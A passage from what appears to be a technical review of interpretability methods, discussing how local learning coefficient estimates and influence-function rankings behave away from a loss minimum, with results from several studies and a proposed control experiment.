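Their sampler settings do guard against a large slope error. They avoided settings at which the sampler spent much of its time at policies better than the checkpoint's, which would amount to training the agent. They also avoided settings at which the sampler drifted to policies no better than a generic one, or stayed so close to the checkpoint that noise dominated.

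The values are hard to interpret as LLCs. With t = 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies had on average 0.33 more regret than the checkpoint. The reward in one episode can't exceed 1, so these policies performed much worse than the checkpoint, whereas the LLC is defined in terms of vanishingly small increases in regret.

The order of the phases is more reliable. A slope could explain the difference between the first two averages only if it hid a rise in regret of about 0.1 in the first phase, where the measured rise was 0.028. That is unlikely if the chains rarely found better policies than the checkpoint's.

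The third phase gives the clearest evidence. The policy is close to optimal by then, and regret can't fall below zero, so the checkpoint is close to a global minimum. In every run the estimated LLC declined gradually during this phase while the policy barely changed, whereas a shrinking slope would have raised the estimate.

### Hindsight and prediction

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the evidence from LLC curves "largely retrospective". Researchers detect a transition and match it to a known event after training has ended, and the survey reports no case of anyone predicting a transition in advance.

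Elliott and colleagues derived the general pattern from theory, but that pattern doesn't forecast what a particular run will do. They also fitted a formula that explains 99.3% of the variation in the number of steps the mouse takes to move from the first phase to the second. The formula uses the discount rate, which sets how much the agent values early rewards, and how often the cheese can appear anywhere, but it doesn't use the LLC.

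The lack of a minimum is a bigger problem for making predictions during training than for analyzing a finished run. Researchers can't calibrate the sampler at the final checkpoint while the model is still training, because that checkpoint doesn't exist yet. The settings would have to come from an earlier run and still work where the gradient is large. A fair test would fix the sampler, the smoothing and the rule for detecting a boundary before the new run starts.

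### Recovering training data of a known kind

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training sentences that taught a language model a particular rule or fact. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They also trained comparison models on the same text without the relevant sentences, with one comparison model per corpus covering all the facts. They scored only the test items that the full model got right and the comparison model got wrong.

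Removing the sentences had a large effect on accuracy for some grammatical rules. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%. Accuracy on facts fell by less than 4 percentage points, but only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in another met the condition for scoring.

The scores came from three methods. GradSim compares gradients without using curvature. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with averages of products of compressed gradients, taken from both training and test sentences. K-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix by combining two small matrices for each layer. The comparison method, BM25, is an ordinary keyword search.

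Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and training sentences are ranked by the difference in their influence on the two. The table gives the share of target sentences among the ten highest-ranked.

| Target sentences | Highest share | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
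| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

Sindlinger and colleagues say that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the influence formula, including that of a true minimum, and treat the formula's usefulness as an empirical question. Their conclusions depend only on the ranking it produces, which clearly carries information about the target sentences, although the results come from a single random seed.

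GradSim, which doesn't use curvature, was the weakest of the three influence methods. This suggests that curvature is useful even before training has finished. The comparison can't be used to estimate the error from a non-zero gradient, because all three methods omit the Newton-step correction.

Several of the failures have other likely causes. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for a fact mentioned only one of the fact's two entities. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten. Most of them named a correct entity, so the two groups overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

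The shares in the table also count sentences outside the target group as misses, although the model may have learned something relevant from them. For the rule about "himself", these misses included high-ranking sentences similar to "the boy hurt his knee".

### Removing influential sentences and retraining

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the effect of such sentences directly. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five language models trained on Wikipedia text, each with about 67 million weights. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that do not contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained without those sentences, keeping the same initial weights and data order.

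Removing the sentences selected by score for a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, and the extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The test items differed from those used to compute the scores. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the selected sentences were not just ones that help with all grammar.

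On the five phenomena with enough examples to compare, removing the influential sentences also did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences, selected by keyword search, that contain the phenomenon itself. Recovery rates like those in the table can therefore understate how useful a ranking is.

Dai and colleagues computed the scores at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, where the training gradient need not be zero. They interpret the scores through the PBRF, as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as direct predictions of the result of retraining. The experiment shows that the scores still contain information about that result, at least for large groups.

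This result can be consistent with the tests on small networks, where influence scores for single examples had almost no correlation with retraining from scratch, because even a very weak correlation is enough to select a large group with a large combined effect. If the scores have a correlation of 0.05 with the true effects and both follow a normal distribution, the top 2.5% of sentences have an average effect 0.12 standard deviations above the mean. If the effects of different sentences also add up, the total for 60,000 such sentences is about 7,000 single-sentence standard deviations above average, while the total for a random group of the same size typically varies by only about 245.

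Success at this task therefore provides little evidence about the score of any one sentence. It would not justify claiming that a particular document taught the model a rule, or predicting how much accuracy would change without that document.

The results also don't show how much better the scores would be at a minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues compared models trained on different numbers of tokens, but the models trained on more tokens also had more varied data and, above 1.3 billion tokens, a larger network. Dai and colleagues scored each model at a single checkpoint. Neither experiment changed the distance from a minimum while keeping everything else the same.

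### The missing control

A suitable experiment would train two copies of the same checkpoint on the same data for the same number of steps. The learning rate would decay to zero for the first copy and stay at its original value for the second. The second copy is a control, because extra training changes the weights even when the gradient doesn't shrink. The experimenter would repeat the LLC estimate or the influence ranking on both copies and record the gradient norm each time.

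A difference between the copies might not come from the gradient, because learning-rate decay also lets the weights move into sharper regions. The Newton-step correction can help check this for influence scores. If the gradient caused the difference, the corrected scores at the original checkpoint should resemble the uncorrected scores after the decay. The damping would again need retuning at each checkpoint.

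For the transformer stages, the experimenter could make such copies at several points on either side of each boundary. If the boundaries stayed at the same steps after the decay, their timing would not depend on the gradient. If the estimates from early checkpoints rose the most, part of the original upward trend probably came from the gradient.

The environment in the cheese experiment has only 14,520 states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly. A similar calculation could give the gradient of the regret without sampling noise, and so show more directly whether the weights are close to a stationary point during each plateau.

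The recovery test by Sindlinger and colleagues is well suited to the same control for influence functions. The target sentences are already known, so testing a further-trained checkpoint requires computing new scores but not training another model without those sentences. They estimate that reproducing all their reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, so adding a few checkpoints from training with a decaying learning rate should be feasible.
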